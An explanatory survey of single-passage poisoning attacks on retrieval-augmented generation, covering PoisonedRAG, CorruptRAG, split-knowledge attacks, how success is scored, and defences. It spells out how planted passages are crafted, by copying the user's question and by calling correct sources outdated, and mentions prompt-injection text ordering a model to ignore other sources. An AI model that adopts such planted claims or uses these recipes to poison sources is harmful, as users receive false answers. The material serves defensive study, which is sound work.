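# Single-document poisoning attacks on retrieval-augmented generation

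## How one planted passage can change an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of texts and a language model answers a question from what the search found. Companies use it on their internal documents, and AI search products such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews use it on the web. The retrieved text helps because a language model's training data stop at some date and a model without sources sometimes invents facts. But anyone who can add text to the collection can put a false statement in front of the model when it answers, which researchers call poisoning. The version that takes the least effort uses a single passage for each question. The attacks below all use text, though Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2026), in *One Pic Is All It Takes*, published a similar attack that plants one image in systems that retrieve screenshots of document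 pages.

### From question to answer

A RAG system starts from a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia, a company's manuals or a crawl of the web. Software cuts the documents into passages, which the system stores and returns. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) consider *PoisonedRAG* the first attack of this kind on RAG. For one of their test systems, they cut every English Wikipedia article into 100-word pieces, which gave 21,015,324 passages.

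A program called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Contriever, the default retriever in many of these experiments, uses lists of 768 numbers. When a user asks a question, an encoder turns it into a list of the same length, and the retriever scores each passage by comparing the two lists. The score is usually the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results.

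score(q, p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

Some systems use cosine similarity, which also divides by the lengths of the two embedding vectors. Others, such as BM25, skip embeddings and score passages by the words they share with the question. The retriever returns the k best-scoring passages, called the top-k, where k is often five. The system pastes these passages and the question into a prompt, and a language model, called the generator, writes the reply. Zou and colleagues used a prompt that instructs the model to answer briefly from the passages and to say it doesn't know if they don't contain the answer.

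One question in their test set is "Who wrote the theme song for *Mission: Impossible*?" The correct answer is Lalo Schifrin. In a clean collection, the top five passages might include one on the theme, one on Schifrin's career, and three on the series and films that don't name a composer. The first two give the answer, and the generator very probably learned it in training too, so it writes "Lalo Schifrin".

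Suppose someone who wants the answer to be "John Williams" adds one passage to the collection, a couple of fluent sentences that reuse the question's words and name Williams as the composer. The encoder treats it like any other text, and because it is so close to the question, it scores near the top and replaces the weakest of the five clean passages. The prompt now contains two passages that name Schifrin, one that names Williams, and two that don't identify the composer, with nothing to show who wrote each one.

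The generator's response depends on the model and on the wording of the planted passage. It may answer Schifrin, answer Williams, or report that the sources disagree. When Zou and colleagues planted five passages for this question in 2024, GPT-4 answered John Williams. An attacker with one passage must overcome four clean ones, although not all four will state the answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that for most of a sample of 50 questions, fewer than three of the top five passages stated the answer.

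### Two conditions and a formula

The attack therefore succeeds only if the retriever returns the planted passage among the top-k and the generator gives the planted answer when it reads that passage. Zou and colleagues named these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

A text that meets only one of these conditions is easy to make but rarely works. Zou and colleagues planted texts that contained only the question. The retriever returned them almost every time, but the system gave the target answer (the false answer the attacker wants) for only 2 to 6 of 100 questions. The researchers also planted strings of characters optimised to steer a language model. The retriever never returned those, and the system gave the target answer for 1 or 2 of 100 questions.

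The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of target questions for which the system gives the target answer. Let r be the retrieval rate, the share of target questions for which the planted passage enters the top-k. Let c be the conditional success rate, which is attack success over those questions only, and let b be the rate at which the target answer turns up although the planted passage stayed out. Then:

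ASR = r × c + (1 − r) × b

The target answer is normally an arbitrary wrong answer, so b should be tiny, and the strings that never reached the prompt put it at 1 or 2%. With r at 97% and b at 2%, the last term adds about 0.06 of a percentage point. Dropping it leaves the working formula:

**ASR = retrieval rate × conditional success rate**

*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both stages of one attack. The retriever returned the planted passage for 97 of 100 questions, and the generator adopted the target answer on 82 of those 97 (84.5%). Of the 18 failures, three came from retrieval and 15 from the generator. The overall success rate is exactly the product of the two stages' rates (0.97 × 0.845 = 0.82) because, under the paper's scoring, an attack succeeds only if the passage was in the top five.

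Papers often report the retrieval rate as recall, or R@5. Some also report an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of the top five passages that the attacker planted. With one planted passage and k = 5, the highest possible F1 is about 0.33, so a score of 0.33 in these papers means that the retriever returned the planted passage nearly every time.

### What the attacker knows and can do

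A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. In the usual threat model for single-passage attacks, the attacker knows the target question and its correct answer. The attacker cannot read the other passages in the collection and has no access to the internals of the retriever or the generator, which makes this a black-box attack. The attacker can only add a passage, leaving the clean passages unchanged.

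Studies differ in how much access they assume the attacker has. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot query the generator directly, yet they justify the attacker's knowledge of the correct answer by saying that the attacker can ask the RAG system the question beforehand and read the reply. This hardly matters for questions about theme songs, since the answers are public. Zhao and colleagues give their attacker more access, allowing six ordinary questions to the target system before the passage is planted and one afterwards.

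"One passage" means one per target question. An experiment with 100 target questions plants 100 passages, each with text specific to its own question, and someone who wanted to falsify a thousand unrelated answers should expect to write about a thousand. Even 100 is next to nothing in a large collection: in one of 2.68 million passages it is about one in 27,000. The reach of each passage is narrow too. Zhao and colleagues added all 100 of their passages to that collection at once and asked 100 unrelated questions, and no planted passage entered the top five for any of them. (Zero in 100 still leaves room for a true rate of up to 3.7%.)

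Studies mostly assume that an attacker can get the passage into the collection. An attacker could edit Wikipedia, publish a web page, or, as an insider, add a file to a company's archive. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. In experiments, though, researchers insert the passage directly, so the reported ASR doesn't account for the chance that an editor or spam filter removes it before the system retrieves it.

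### The shared test questions

Most of the experiments draw on three public question-answering datasets, each with its own collection.

| Dataset | Passages | Source of the passages | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | Wikipedia | Google searches |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | Wikipedia | Questions that combine several facts |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | Web documents found through Bing | Bing searches |

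Zou and colleagues randomly drew 100 closed-ended questions (ones with a specific factual answer) from each dataset. GPT-4 wrote a false target answer for each question, and the researchers checked by hand that it differed from the true one. Zhao and colleagues reused these 300 questions. Zhang and colleagues used the same method but drew their own 100 questions per dataset, so the same success rate in two papers may come from different questions.

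The systems make mistakes even without an attack. The clean system of Zhao and colleagues, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as generator, correctly answered 66 of the 100 targets from Natural Questions, 68 from HotpotQA and 87 from MS MARCO. For about a third of the targets in the two Wikipedia collections, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a successful attack therefore replaces a wrong answer or a refusal. This had little effect on the measured success rate of their own attack, which fell by two to four points when they counted only the questions that the clean system got right.

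A hundred questions is a small sample for measuring an attack's success rate. If an attack succeeds on 70 of 100, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 0.046. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 9 percentage points, to either side, so the true rate could plausibly be anything from 61% to 79%. The margin is widest at a 50% success rate, at nearly 10 points, and narrows towards 0 and 100%.

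Comparisons between attacks are even less reliable. If two attacks each succeed about 70% of the time on separate sets of 100 questions, their success rates must differ by about 13 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Running both on the same questions helps, because the comparison then depends only on the questions where their results differ. Even so, Zhao and colleagues could not separate two versions of their attack that scored 82% and 73%. The higher-scoring version succeeded on 15 questions where the other failed, and failed on 6 where the other succeeded. An exact test gave p = 0.078, above the customary threshold of 0.05. Many differences between published attacks are about this size, and a ranking based on a gap of five or six points over 100 questions means very little.

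### Deciding whether an attack worked

To measure an attack's success, evaluators must decide whether each reply counts as the target answer. The simplest method, substring matching, searches the reply for the text of the target answer. It takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same reply, but it counts any mention of the target answer as a success, even when the reply rejects that answer.

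Zou and colleagues describe an attack meant to make GPT-4 answer that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*. GPT-4 replied that Williams wrote it in an alternate universe and that in our reality Andrew Lloyd Webber did. A user would have gotten the right answer, but substring matching counted the attack as successful because the reply contained "John Williams". Zhang and colleagues point out that short target answers cause the same error, since "no" matches the reply "I do not know".

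Defences make the overcounting worse, because a system that explains why it discards a source will tend to name the false answer. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) examines this for TrustRAG, a defence against planted passages. String matching does not distinguish replies that endorse the false answer from replies that reject it. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG showed no net gain by this measure, preventing 20 replies that contained the target answer and introducing 20 new ones. A judge model gave different results when it rescored the same saved replies.

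Substring matching can also undercount. When GPT-4 was asked how many seasons *From Dusk till Dawn* has, it replied "two seasons", which didn't match the target answer "2". Zhang and colleagues compared substring matching and a judge model with their own reading of the replies on MS MARCO. For the *PoisonedRAG* attack, cut down to one passage, substring matching gave an attack success rate of 58%, the judge model 69% and the human check 73%. The 15-point difference between substring matching and the human check is larger than the sampling error. For Zhang and colleagues' own two attacks, the three methods agreed to within three points, so the choice of method can change the measured gap between attacks as well as their individual success rates.

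In judge scoring, another language model reads the question, the target answer and the reply, then decides whether the attack succeeded. Such judges have agreed closely with people where researchers have compared them. *ToxicRAG* (2026) compares a judge with the majority vote of three annotators on 300 replies. The two agreed on 285, and their success counts were nearly equal, at 203 for the judge and 202 for the annotators. The paper acknowledges that this does not rule out shared errors. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 150 of their judge's verdicts by hand and found 98% of them correct.

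Agreement between the judge and people is useful only if both are answering a sensible question, and the papers ask different questions. Zhang and colleagues' judge checks whether the reply contains the target answer, so it could count a reply that mentions the answer but rejects it. Zhao and colleagues require the reply to adopt the target answer as its own conclusion, and their instructions exclude negations, unendorsed quotations and numbers inside longer numbers, such as 36 in 1936. *PURPOSE* (2026) labels replies as supporting only the correct answer, only the target answer, both or neither, and counts "both" as a success for the attack.

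Suppose a system replies that one source dates an event to 1850 and another to 1875, and that it cannot tell which is right. *PURPOSE* counts this as a successful attack because the user no longer gets a clear correct answer, but Zhao and colleagues count it as a failed one.

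## PoisonedRAG: the same attack with one passage instead of five

PoisonedRAG, the 2024 attack of Zou and colleagues, planted five passages for each question in systems that retrieve five, and succeeded about nine times in ten. When later researchers cut the attack down to one passage, its success rate on Natural Questions dropped to between 44 and 69%. But an experiment from October 2026 found that in nearly every successful five-passage attack, one of the five would have been enough on its own. These results look contradictory mostly because the generator was given different text alongside the poisoned passage in each experiment.

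### Copying the question

Each PoisonedRAG passage opens with a word-for-word copy of the target question, which gets the passage retrieved. The rest is about 30 words of text, usually written by GPT-4, that states the target answer as fact.

Zou and colleagues checked each text before planting it. They gave it to the model as the only context, asked the question, and generated a new text if the reply wasn't the target answer, up to 50 times. This took an average of 1.2 to 2.7 queries per text, depending on the dataset. Nearly every text had therefore already produced the target answer once, by itself, before it entered a collection.

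Copying the question works because a dense retriever scores a passage by comparing its embedding with the question's. Contriever uses a single encoder for questions and passages, so a passage that contained only the question would have the same embedding as the question and a cosine similarity of 1, the highest possible. The 30 words that follow the question change the embedding only a little, because they are about the same subject and reuse its names. A clean passage usually covers other things too, and perhaps only one sentence of it bears on the question. Copying the question requires no access to the retriever, so it works in a black-box attack.

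The dot product has no such maximum, so a passage with a longer embedding vector can outscore a closer match. In practice this made no difference. On Natural Questions, the planted passages took 96% of the places in the top five under either measure, and 96 to 98% across three retrievers.

Zou and colleagues also planted the model-written texts without the question in front. These took only 48% of the places on Natural Questions, and 36% instead of 89% on MS MARCO. The share on HotpotQA hardly changed, at 99%, probably because its questions name several people or things that a text answering them has to repeat. The copied question may also help at the generation stage. When the researchers replaced it with a string of words optimised against the retriever's internals, the planted passages still filled every place on HotpotQA, but the success rate with Google's PaLM 2 as generator fell from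 99% to 94%. They suspected that the question had been influencing the generator, although the gap is too small to rely on.

Users won't usually type the attacker's exact words. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each target question, then asked the new versions without changing the planted passages. On Natural Questions, the planted passages' share of the top five results fell from 96% to 83% and the success rate from 97% to 87%. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with one planted passage, the retrieval rate fell from 99% to 91% and the success rate from 69% to 65%. The attack evidently still works most of the time when the planted passage contains only an approximate copy of the user's question.

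### Five passages for five places

Zou and colleagues tested eight generators, all from 2023 or earlier, including PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several Llama 2 and Vicuna models. With five passages per question, the success rate was 88–97% on Natural Questions, 93–99% on HotpotQA and 89–96% on MS MARCO.

The planted passages took 96% of the top-five places on Natural Questions, 100% on HotpotQA and 89% on the third dataset. A generator answering a Natural Questions target therefore read an average of 4.8 planted passages and 0.2 clean ones. On HotpotQA, the attacker had written every passage in the prompt, so the generator had no competing source.

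A single clean passage could still make the attack fail. One target question was who wrote the song "What Child Is This?", and the planted passages named John Newton. The retriever also returned a clean passage that credited William Chatterton Dix, and GPT-4 answered Dix. In other failures, the planted text mentioned the correct answer it was meant to replace, and the generator gave that answer instead.

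Zou and colleagues varied how many of the top five passages were planted and measured the success rate at each count. They put the planted passages directly in the prompt, bypassing retrieval, so these rates are conditional on the planted passages being retrieved.

| Planted passages in the top five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
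| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

PoisonedRAG therefore already reported that the attack works about half the time with one passage. The table also shows no jump in success at three planted passages, where they become a majority of the five retrieved. On Natural Questions, the largest gain comes from adding the second passage. Zhang and colleagues found that usually fewer than three of the clean top five passages state the correct answer, so two planted passages will often match or outnumber the correct ones.

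Zou and colleagues also tried diluting the attack by retrieving more text. When five of the 50 retrieved passages were planted, the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions.

### Reruns with one passage

Two later papers used PoisonedRAG, limited to one passage, as a baseline for their own attacks. Zhang and colleagues compared it with CorruptRAG on four GPT models. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 52% of the time with GPT-4o, 54% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 58% with GPT-4 Turbo and 69% with GPT-4o mini. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared it with AuthChain on six models. PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions ranged from 44% with GPT-4o to 67% with DeepSeek-V3.

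Nearly all of the drop from the five-passage figures happens when the generator reads the poisoned passage next to clean ones. The single passage reached the top five for 99% of the questions in one study and 97% in the other. Dividing the attack success rates by these retrieval rates gives a success rate of roughly 45 to 70% when the passage is retrieved.

Most of the generators differ between the 2024 experiments and the reruns, and newer models might resist false passages better or worse regardless of how many there are. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 appear in both. *One Shot Dominance* matches the 2024 setup most closely, since Chang and colleagues reused Zou and colleagues' 100 questions per dataset and kept Contriever and k = 5.

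| Generator | Planted passages | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 54% | 69% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 97% | 93% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 51% | 49% | 41% |

The drops range from 29 to 51 points, far more than sampling error would explain. OpenAI may have changed the models behind those names between the two studies, which could account for some of the difference.

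The reruns sometimes gave different results. With GPT-4o on MS MARCO, Zhang and colleagues measured a 61% success rate and Chang and colleagues 25%. Scoring probably explains part of the gap. Chang and colleagues used substring matching, while Zhang and colleagues seem to have reported scores from their judge model, which counted more successes than substring matching did in the same replies. The two groups also used different questions and generated their own planted texts. The single passage succeeded at least half the time in 24 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset across the two papers.

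*Prevented is Not Protected*, by Chahana Dahal and Zuobin Xiong, gives a cleaner comparison because it tests one and then five planted PoisonedRAG passages on the same questions with the same generators. It retrieves with Contriever at k = 5 and scores answers by substring matching. The clean column shows how often the target answer appeared with nothing planted.

| Generator | Dataset | Clean | One planted | Five planted |
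|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Natural Questions | 2% | 64% | 92% |
| Llama-3-8B | HotpotQA | 17% | 60% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | HotpotQA | 8% | 57% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 5% | 72% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | HotpotQA | 19% | 80% | 100% |

The Llama model with 70 billion parameters did little better against the attack than the one with 8 billion. The clean column is high on HotpotQA, where a system that guesses wrongly between two possible answers can give the target answer by accident. Of the 60 one-passage successes with Llama-3-8B on that dataset, 14 were on questions for which the model gave the target answer even without an attack.

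All the counts fell when Dahal and Xiong used a judge model to determine whether the Llama-3-8B replies endorsed the target answer. On HotpotQA, 35 in 100 replies were judged to endorse it with one passage and 77 with five. On Natural Questions, the figures were 42 and 59, but the judge gave no clear verdict on 25 of the five-passage replies. The gap there is therefore poorly measured, though five passages did better than one by all of these counts.

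### Keeping one passage of the five

Dahal and Xiong then tested whether the attack needed several of the five passages in combination or only one. For the questions where the attack had succeeded, they reran the generator on edited versions of the original prompt. In one edit, they removed every planted passage, left the remaining passages in order and fetched no replacements. If the target answer disappeared, the planted passages had caused it. In another, they kept one planted passage at a time and recorded whether any of the five was enough to restore the target answer.

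With five planted passages per question, Llama-3-8B gave the target answer for 92 of 100 Natural Questions questions. For 90 of these, it had not given that answer before the attack, and for 87 of the 90, it stopped giving it when the planted passages were removed. In 91 of the 92 successes, at least one of the five passages was enough on its own to produce the target answer. The same was true of all 96 successes on HotpotQA with Llama-3-8B and all 95 with Llama-3.1-70B.

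"Alone" could mean that the planted passage beat four clean passages, or that the generator had nothing else to read. The first would be a much stronger attack. The paper's description of the test doesn't make clear whether clean passages stayed in the prompt. For HotpotQA, however, the five planted passages had filled the entire top five, so removing four without replacing them left the generator with only the attacker's passage.

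The runs with a single planted passage suggest that the clean passages were removed in the other cases too. In the single-passage runs, Dahal and Xiong counted the planted passage as sufficient in 57 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA and 60 of 64 on Natural Questions. If the clean passages had stayed, the edited prompt would have been identical to the original, and every attack should have succeeded again, apart from random variation in the model's output.

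If so, the removal test largely repeats a check that Zou and colleagues made when they created the passages, discarding any text that failed to produce the target answer as the sole context. Dahal and Xiong used passages from that attack with different generators, so a result near 100% shows that the passages also work on other models. It is little evidence of how they perform when the context also contains clean text.

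### Why one passage suffices in one test and often fails in the other

In the same paper's tests on Natural Questions, five passages succeeded for 92 questions and one passage for 64, so one passage placed beside clean ones failed for at least 28 of the 92 questions where five had succeeded. The same was true of at least 36 of 96 questions on HotpotQA, and at least 38 of 95 with the 70-billion-parameter model. One passage is therefore often not enough, which is consistent with the finding that at least one of five was enough because the two results measure different things.

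The removal test covers only successful attacks, so it omits the questions where even five passages failed. This matters little, since including the eight Natural Questions failures would lower the 99% only to 91%. The "at least one" criterion matters much more, because the attacker in the removal test gets five tries at each question and keeps the best, whereas an attacker who plants one passage has to choose it beforehand.

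Suppose, for example, that each passage works half the time and that the five succeed or fail independently. The chance that all five fail is 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32, so at least one works for about 97% of questions. This kind of test could then make it look as if one passage nearly always suffices, even though any given passage works only half the time.

Real passages are not independent, because the same model wrote all five for the same question and the same false answer. If the generator has learned the subject well, they will tend to fail together. Suppose each passage works nine times in ten on half of the questions and one time in ten on the other half. The average passage still works half the time, but at least one of five works for only about 70% of questions. With perfect correlation the figure would be 50%. This toy model also leaves out the clean passages and the fact that the real test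 includes only attacks that had already succeeded. Counting how often a randomly chosen one of the five worked alone would show how much the extra tries contribute, but the paper's tables record only whether any of them did.

The remaining difference is competition from clean passages. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, Dahal and Xiong sorted the prompts by how much of the clean evidence for the correct answer they still contained. The attack succeeded for 10 of the 21 questions with all of the evidence, 31 of the 57 with some of it, and 19 of the 22 with none. The groups are small, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a large gap between the last group and the rest. With five planted passages, doubling the top-k to ten added five clean passages and lowered the attack's success on HotpotQA from 96% to 78%. With one planted passage, the same change barely affected success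 (60% to 59%), perhaps because the extra passages ranked sixth to tenth and seldom contained much evidence.

Chang and colleagues controlled more tightly how much correct evidence the false text competed with. They chose 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any retrieved text, replaced the correct answer with a wrong one in genuine documents, and mixed these with documents that gave the correct answer. When correct documents made up half of the mixture, GPT-4o gave the false answer 17.9% of the time. This fell to 7.6% at two-thirds and 2.5% at three-quarters. GPT-3.5's rate fell from 37.6% to 7.6% over the same range. These conditions are harder for an attacker than those in the PoisonedRAG reruns, because the models knew the answers and every clean document supported them. Ordinary top-five results contain far less support for the correct answer, which is a large part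 of why a single poisoned passage succeeds as often as it does.

Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested a defence called correct knowledge expansion, a stronger version of retrieving more text. It cut the success rate of the one-passage PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions from 69% to 14%.

Most of the advantage of planting five passages instead of one comes from pushing clean passages out of the prompt. An attacker also has a reason to plant several if the system takes a separate answer from each passage and holds a vote. Five can also be harder to detect than one. Dahal and Xiong tested a simple detector that makes the system decline to answer when the gaps between the retrieval scores of the top five passages are unusual. They set its threshold on clean questions to give a false alarm rate of about 1%. On HotpotQA, it caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one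 planted passage and none of 96 with five. On Natural Questions, it caught 32 of 64 with one and 1 of 92 with five.

The likely reason is that the copied question, which gets the planted passage retrieved, also makes it stand out. One passage that begins with the user's question scores well above four ordinary ones, and a defender can measure the gap. When all five passages begin with the question, their scores are similar and the gap disappears. The result held when the researchers gave clean and planted passages the same length limit and when they switched to cosine similarity, so neither factor explains it.

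### A planted passage that needs a clean one

Dahal and Xiong also built a split-knowledge attack, which was supposed to produce the target answer only if the generator combined the planted passage with a fact from a clean one. For a question about where a film's director was born, for example, a clean passage might name the director and the planted passage might give that person a false birthplace.

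They prepared 311 HotpotQA questions and ran the generator on four versions of each prompt: with both passages, with only the clean one, with only the planted one, and with neither. All four versions kept the other retrieved passages. They counted a strict success only if the target answer appeared with both passages present and in none of the other three versions.

With Contriever and Llama-3-8B, the system gave the target answer to 27 of the 311 questions under attack, compared with 10 when nothing was planted. Of the 27, 7 were strict successes. In 17 of the 27, the planted passage was enough alone, although it was designed not to be. With BGE, another retriever, 2 of 18 target answers were strict successes. With Llama-3.1-70B, none of 18 were, although that model gave the target answer to 57 of 100 questions when attacked with one ordinary PoisonedRAG passage.

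Some of the failures come from retrieval, since Contriever returned the clean passage and the planted one together for only 149 of the 311 questions. But even on those 149, the strict success rate is under 5%. This kind of planted passage works only if the generator correctly combines it with a clean passage that the attacker does not control. The test covers one dataset and one way of constructing the passages, so a better design might succeed more often. An attacker who writes both halves has an easier task. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided the false claim between two planted passages and reported success rates above 80%.

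## CorruptRAG: a passage that calls the other sources outdated

When a single PoisonedRAG passage fails, it is mostly because the clean passages retrieved with it support the correct answer. CorruptRAG, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, counters this by planting a passage that claims the sources giving the correct answer are out of date. Across three datasets and four GPT models, it succeeded on 84 to 98% of target questions, compared with 52 to 83% for PoisonedRAG with one passage.

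### One passage as a constraint

Zhang and colleagues object to planting five passages because it costs more work and gives a defender more to notice. The point about detection is weaker than it sounds, since Dahal and Xiong's detector caught one planted passage far more often than five. But an attacker who can make only one edit has no choice, so the researchers fixed the number at one and wrote the attack as an optimisation problem. For M target questions q₁ to q_M, with target answers a₁ to a_M, the attacker looks for the passages p₁ to p_M that maximise

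(1/M) × Σᵢ I[ RAG(qᵢ, C ∪ {p₁, …, p_M}) = aᵢ ]

Here C is the clean collection, RAG(…) is the system's answer to a question when it searches the enlarged collection, and I[…] equals 1 if that answer is the target answer and 0 if it isn't. The expression is the attack success rate, with the constraint that each question gets exactly one poisoned passage.

Gradients, which show how a small change to the input changes the output, don't work well for solving this problem, even for an attacker with full access to the model. A passage is either in the top five or not, and the generator picks one word at a time, so the output doesn't change smoothly with the input. A black-box attacker couldn't compute the gradients anyway. Zhang and colleagues therefore approximated a solution by writing one part of the passage to meet the retrieval condition and the rest to meet the generation condition.

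The passage opens with the target question, copied word for word as in PoisonedRAG. It then attributes the correct answer to many outdated and mistaken sources, and ends by presenting the false answer as supported by the most recent data. For a question about how many seasons the television series *The OC* has, the passage calls the correct answer, four, outdated and gives six instead. GPT-4o-mini answered six.

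CorruptRAG's new element is the claim that other sources are outdated. An attacker who knows the correct answer can write this claim without reading the clean passages, because the useful ones will contain that answer. The planted passage describes any source that gives the correct answer as outdated, so a generator that relies on this description may discount all of them.

Zhang and colleagues considered prompt injection, in which the planted text orders the model to ignore everything else and give the target answer. They rejected it because defences can detect commands in retrieved text, but kept it as a baseline. CorruptRAG's text contains no commands, only statements about what other sources contain and what newer data show.

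### Rewriting the template as prose

The simplest version, CorruptRAG-AS, is a fixed template that the attacker fills in with the question, the correct answer and the false answer, without needing a language model. Zhang and colleagues consider it a weakness that the template never combines the question and the answers into a statement of fact. In their example, the question asks which century we live in, and the target answer is "the 19th". They argue that a user who asked whether we are living in the 19th century would still be told no.

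A second version, CorruptRAG-AK (for "adversarial knowledge"), is meant to fix this. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the discrediting claim and the false answer into sentences of about 30 words that state the false fact in full. The generator could then apply that fact to any related question. A model with safety training may restore the correct answer while rewriting, so the researchers tested each text by itself, as in PoisonedRAG, and allowed up to five attempts.

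The argument for related questions is plausible, but the experiments test only the target questions and rephrasings of them. A related question would also have to be similar enough to the copied one for the retriever to return the passage. In the paper's printed examples, the rewritten passages keep most of the template's wording, and the main difference is that each answer is now part of a complete sentence.

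On the target questions, the two versions did about equally well in the original tests. The template scored higher in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the rewritten version scored higher in the other 5. The difference was never more than five points.

### What retrieval explains

Zhang and colleagues compared attacks that have nearly the same effect on the retriever but very different effects on the generator. The table gives their results on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. The last column is the conditional success rate, calculated with the working formula.

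| Attack | Retrieval rate | Attack success rate | Success once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG, template | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| Prompt injection | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| PoisonedRAG, one passage | 99% | 69% | 70% |
| Corpus poisoning | 100% | 2% | 2% |

Corpus poisoning, in the last row, is an older attack that optimises a random string using the retriever's internals. The string reached the top five every time but didn't contain the false answer, so the 2% is roughly how often GPT-4o-mini gives the target answer when the retrieved text doesn't suggest it.

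CorruptRAG's template beats PoisonedRAG by 28 points, and retrieval explains none of that gap, since PoisonedRAG was retrieved slightly more often. Retrieval does explain about 8 of the 12 points between CorruptRAG and prompt injection. If the retriever had returned the injected commands 98% of the time, they would have succeeded on about 93% of questions (0.98 × 94%) instead of 85%. The remaining 4 points or so come from how the generator responded.

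The retrieval rate doesn't record where in the top five the passage lands, but rank doesn't seem to explain PoisonedRAG's lower success either. In the retest by *ToxicRAG*, a planted passage came first for 90% of Natural Questions targets under PoisonedRAG and for 74% under the rewritten CorruptRAG, yet PoisonedRAG succeeded 30 to 46% of the time and CorruptRAG 73 to 77%. (The ranking figure counts any planted passage, including one written for another question.)

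Retrieval looks unimportant in these comparisons because nearly every attack in them copies the question. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested a passage that doesn't. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 to 120 words that simply stated the false answer in the style of a reference work. Korn compared this plain passage with the rewritten CorruptRAG on 921 Natural Questions targets, using GPT-5-mini as the generator and k = 10. Both attacks aimed at the same false answer for each question. The retriever returned CorruptRAG's passage almost every time and the plain passage for about 61.5% of questions. CorruptRAG succeeded on 83.0% of questions. The plain passage succeeded on 32.8% of all questions and 52.1% of those where it was retrieved.

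If the plain passage had always been retrieved and had kept its 52.1% success rate, the gap of 50 points would have shrunk to 31. So about 19 points come from differences in retrieval and 31 from how the generator responded to the text. Korn's analysis likewise attributes most of CorruptRAG's advantage to the wording. The split is approximate because the questions for which a plain passage is retrieved may be easier or harder to attack than the rest.

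### Order, wording and number of passages

Zhang and colleagues then altered their template piece by piece, again with GPT-4o-mini as generator. The table gives attack success rates.

| Version of the template | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 98% | 92% |
| Question moved to the end | 78% | 85% | 75% |
| False answer before the discrediting claim | 88% | 94% | 82% |
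| One keyword deleted (worst of four) | 91% | 96% | 90% |

Moving the question to the end lowered the attack's success rate the most. On Natural Questions the retriever still returned 98% of the passages, so the entire 19-point drop came from the generator. The copied question evidently affects the generator as well as the retriever, as Zou and colleagues suspected from a much smaller difference in their results. Perhaps a question followed directly by a statement looks like a question with its answer. The rewritten version's success rate fell less, from 95% to 87% on Natural Questions and not at all on MS MARCO.

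Putting the false answer before the discrediting claim lowered the template's success rate by 4 to 10 points. On MS MARCO, the retrieval rate fell from 95% to 89%, enough to explain more than half of the lost success. The same reordering changed the rewritten version's success rate by at most three points on each of the three datasets. The order effect is therefore specific to the template, and these results don't show that a discrediting claim has to come first in a fluent passage.

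The researchers tested the keywords by deleting one of four adjectives at a time, two about how old information is and two about whether it is correct. No deletion lowered the success rate by more than six points. Success rates on Natural Questions and MS MARCO also stayed about the same when they raised k from 5 to 30. But low-ranked passages may seldom give the correct answer, so this doesn't show that CorruptRAG can overcome 29 passages that contradict it.

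The template's success rate on Natural Questions varied a little with the retriever, from 97% with Contriever to 92% with a version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO and 90% with ANCE, another dense retriever. The equivalent table for MS MARCO has the Natural Questions figures in its Contriever column, apparently copied by mistake, so its comparison between retrievers is unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues averaged ten runs of each experiment, which reduces the effect of the generator's randomness. It doesn't reduce the effect of which 100 questions were chosen unless each run drew new ones, and they don't specify whether it did. The choice of questions could explain a loss of four or five points, but a loss of 19 is too large for that.

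### Four defences

The researchers tested four defences against their attack. Each cell below gives the attack's success rate on Natural Questions before and after the defence. They tested the added instruction on GPT-4 Turbo, which follows instructions more reliably than the GPT-4o-mini used for the other rows, so the starting figures differ.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG, one passage | Prompt injection | CorruptRAG, template | CorruptRAG, rewritten |
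|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the query | 69% → 65% | not tested | 97% → 91% | 95% → 90% |
| Instruction to ignore commands | not tested | 78% → 63% | 94% → 94% | 93% → 92% |
| Detection by a model | not tested | 85% → 6% | 97% → 94% | 95% → 92% |
| Adding correct passages | 69% → 14% | not tested | 97% → 80% | 95% → 81% |

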